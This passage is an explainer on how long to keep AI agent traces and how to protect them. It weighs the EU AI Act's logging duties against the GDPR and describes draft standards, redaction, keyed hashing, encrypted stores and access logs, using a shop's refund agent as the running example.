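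This is a plausible account of what goes wrong. A log can show that a recruitment agent rejected an applicant at 14:02 and that an employee confirmed the rejection at 14:03, but not whether the employee knew they were supposed to check the reasons. As a reading of the law, however, the account goes further than the text, which mentions the people involved only for biometric identification. A company can record who approved a decision and what was on their screen without first settling the legal question.

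### The GDPR's limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. It therefore covers the refund agent already if the shop is in the EU or sells to people there. Article 5 of the GDPR contains two principles that limit traces:

- **Data minimisation:** the shop may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.
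- **Storage limitation:** it may keep the data in a form that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires.

Neither principle sets a fixed retention period, so the shop has to choose one and be able to justify it. The possibility that a trace might be needed one day is a weak justification. Replacing names with customer numbers reduces the risk, but the law still applies to the trace because the shop can look up who each number belongs to.

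The six-month minimum conflicts with the GDPR less than it seems to, because Articles 19 and 26(6) both allow for other rules, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. That is fair for high-risk systems, but the shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop can't use the minimum to justify keeping six months of refund conversations.

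On a plain reading, the six-month minimum covers whatever the system logs automatically, though it doesn't require even a recruitment agent to log every message. A company that logs applicants' full messages may therefore have to keep them for six months along with the timestamps, so it needs to choose which fields to log before choosing how long to keep them.

Customers can also ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would probably include reasoning text that calls them a liar. They can ask the company to delete their data too, but it can keep what it needs for legal duties and legal claims. The shop could normally delete a chat about a late parcel but keep the record of the $120 in its accounts.

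A schedule for the refund agent might look like this. The periods are examples and would depend on national law.

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, time, order, amount, outcome, release and policy version of every call | As long as the payment records | Accounts and most disputes |
| Full content of runs with a refund, a denied call or a complaint | One year, if customers can dispute a refund for a year | Disputes about what the customer asked for |
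| Reasoning text | 90 days | Finding faults in a new release |
| Full content of a random 1% of other runs | Six months | Finding harm that no label anticipated |
| Full content of the remaining runs | 30 days | Faults and attacks that staff notice quickly |

An open dispute should stop the clock. If the customer complains on day 360, software mustn't delete the conversation on day 365.

### Draft standards and NIST's plans

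ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, still appears to be an unpublished draft. Adam Leon Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it had just reached the final draft stage, and an undated listing of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives the same status.

In the earlier draft that CEN, the European standards body, circulated in November 2025, what an AI system should log depends mainly on risk, and there is no universal answer. Providers have to explain and justify their criteria for logging an event, their privacy constraints and their retention policy, and say what the system does when its log is full. For the refund agent, they would have to say whether it stops making payments or continues without recording them.

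CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a European companion draft from May 2026, goes further on retention. It requires the provider of a system that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute that harm. For a recruitment agent, this could be much longer than six months, because an applicant may learn only years later that the agent had rejected older people more often.

Two definitions in the European draft also suit agents well. Traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That requires release identifiers. An "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, which would cover a refund the agent promised but never made.

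If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, so companies that wait for the final text would have only about six months to change their logging before the duties start.

In the United States, NIST doesn't seem to have issued finished guidance on what agent traces should contain. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* (2026) reports that the institute took comments until 2 April on a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, lists logging among the potential topics, along with linking users' identities to the agents that act for them. The project would focus on agents inside a company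 that controls both the agents and the systems they reach. The refund agent fits this only partly, because its payment tool belongs to somebody else.

### Protecting the content that remains

#### Redaction

Redaction software searches text for sensitive values, such as card numbers and email addresses, and replaces them before the harness stores the trace. It is good at finding values with a fixed format but much worse with sentences like "my neighbour has just left hospital", which contain no pattern to search for.

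Redaction can also destroy the evidence. If a customer asks for a refund on order A-1047 and the agent refunds A-1074, replacing every order number with `[ORDER]` hides the mistake. Giving each distinct order number its own label, such as `[ORDER-1]` and `[ORDER-2]`, preserves the difference.

A hash also works as a label, but only if it is made with a secret key. Without the key, anyone with the trace could hash all 10,000 possible order numbers, A-0000 to A-9999, in under a second and see which one matches. Storing the key outside the trace store prevents this attack. Staff can still link a customer's runs to each other, which helps fraud investigators but remains a privacy risk.

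Redaction should change only the stored copy. Sethi and colleagues found that a model may invent a value if it receives a placeholder instead of the real one. Because the redacted copy differs from what the model received, a replay is no longer exact.

#### Separate encrypted stores

The separate content store that OpenTelemetry recommends can also be encrypted, with a different key for each conversation. Deleting a key then makes that conversation unreadable, including in backups the shop can't easily edit.

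This also solves a problem with hash chains. Deleting a message from inside a chained log breaks the chain, just as tampering would. The log can instead contain a hash computed from the message and a random value, both of which are kept in the other store. When the shop deletes both, the chain stays intact, and nobody can recover the message by guessing its wording and comparing hashes.

Encrypting the recorded content makes it slower to search. A security officer who wants to find every run in which a document contained a certain hidden instruction has to decrypt all of the runs or maintain a separate index, which is itself sensitive. Losing the key has the same effect as deleting the evidence. Encryption also doesn't stop an employee who has permission to open the content from reading it out of curiosity.

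#### Access logs

An access log records who opened which conversation, when and for what reason. It lets an organisation find out afterwards if a curious employee has read a neighbour's complaint, though it doesn't prevent this. The team whose access is logged shouldn't be able to edit the log.

Access logs take some time and privacy from staff. They hold personal data about employees, so they need their own retention period. If staff have to enter a case number each time they open a conversation, software can list the conversations they opened without a valid one, and a manager can read the list weekly.
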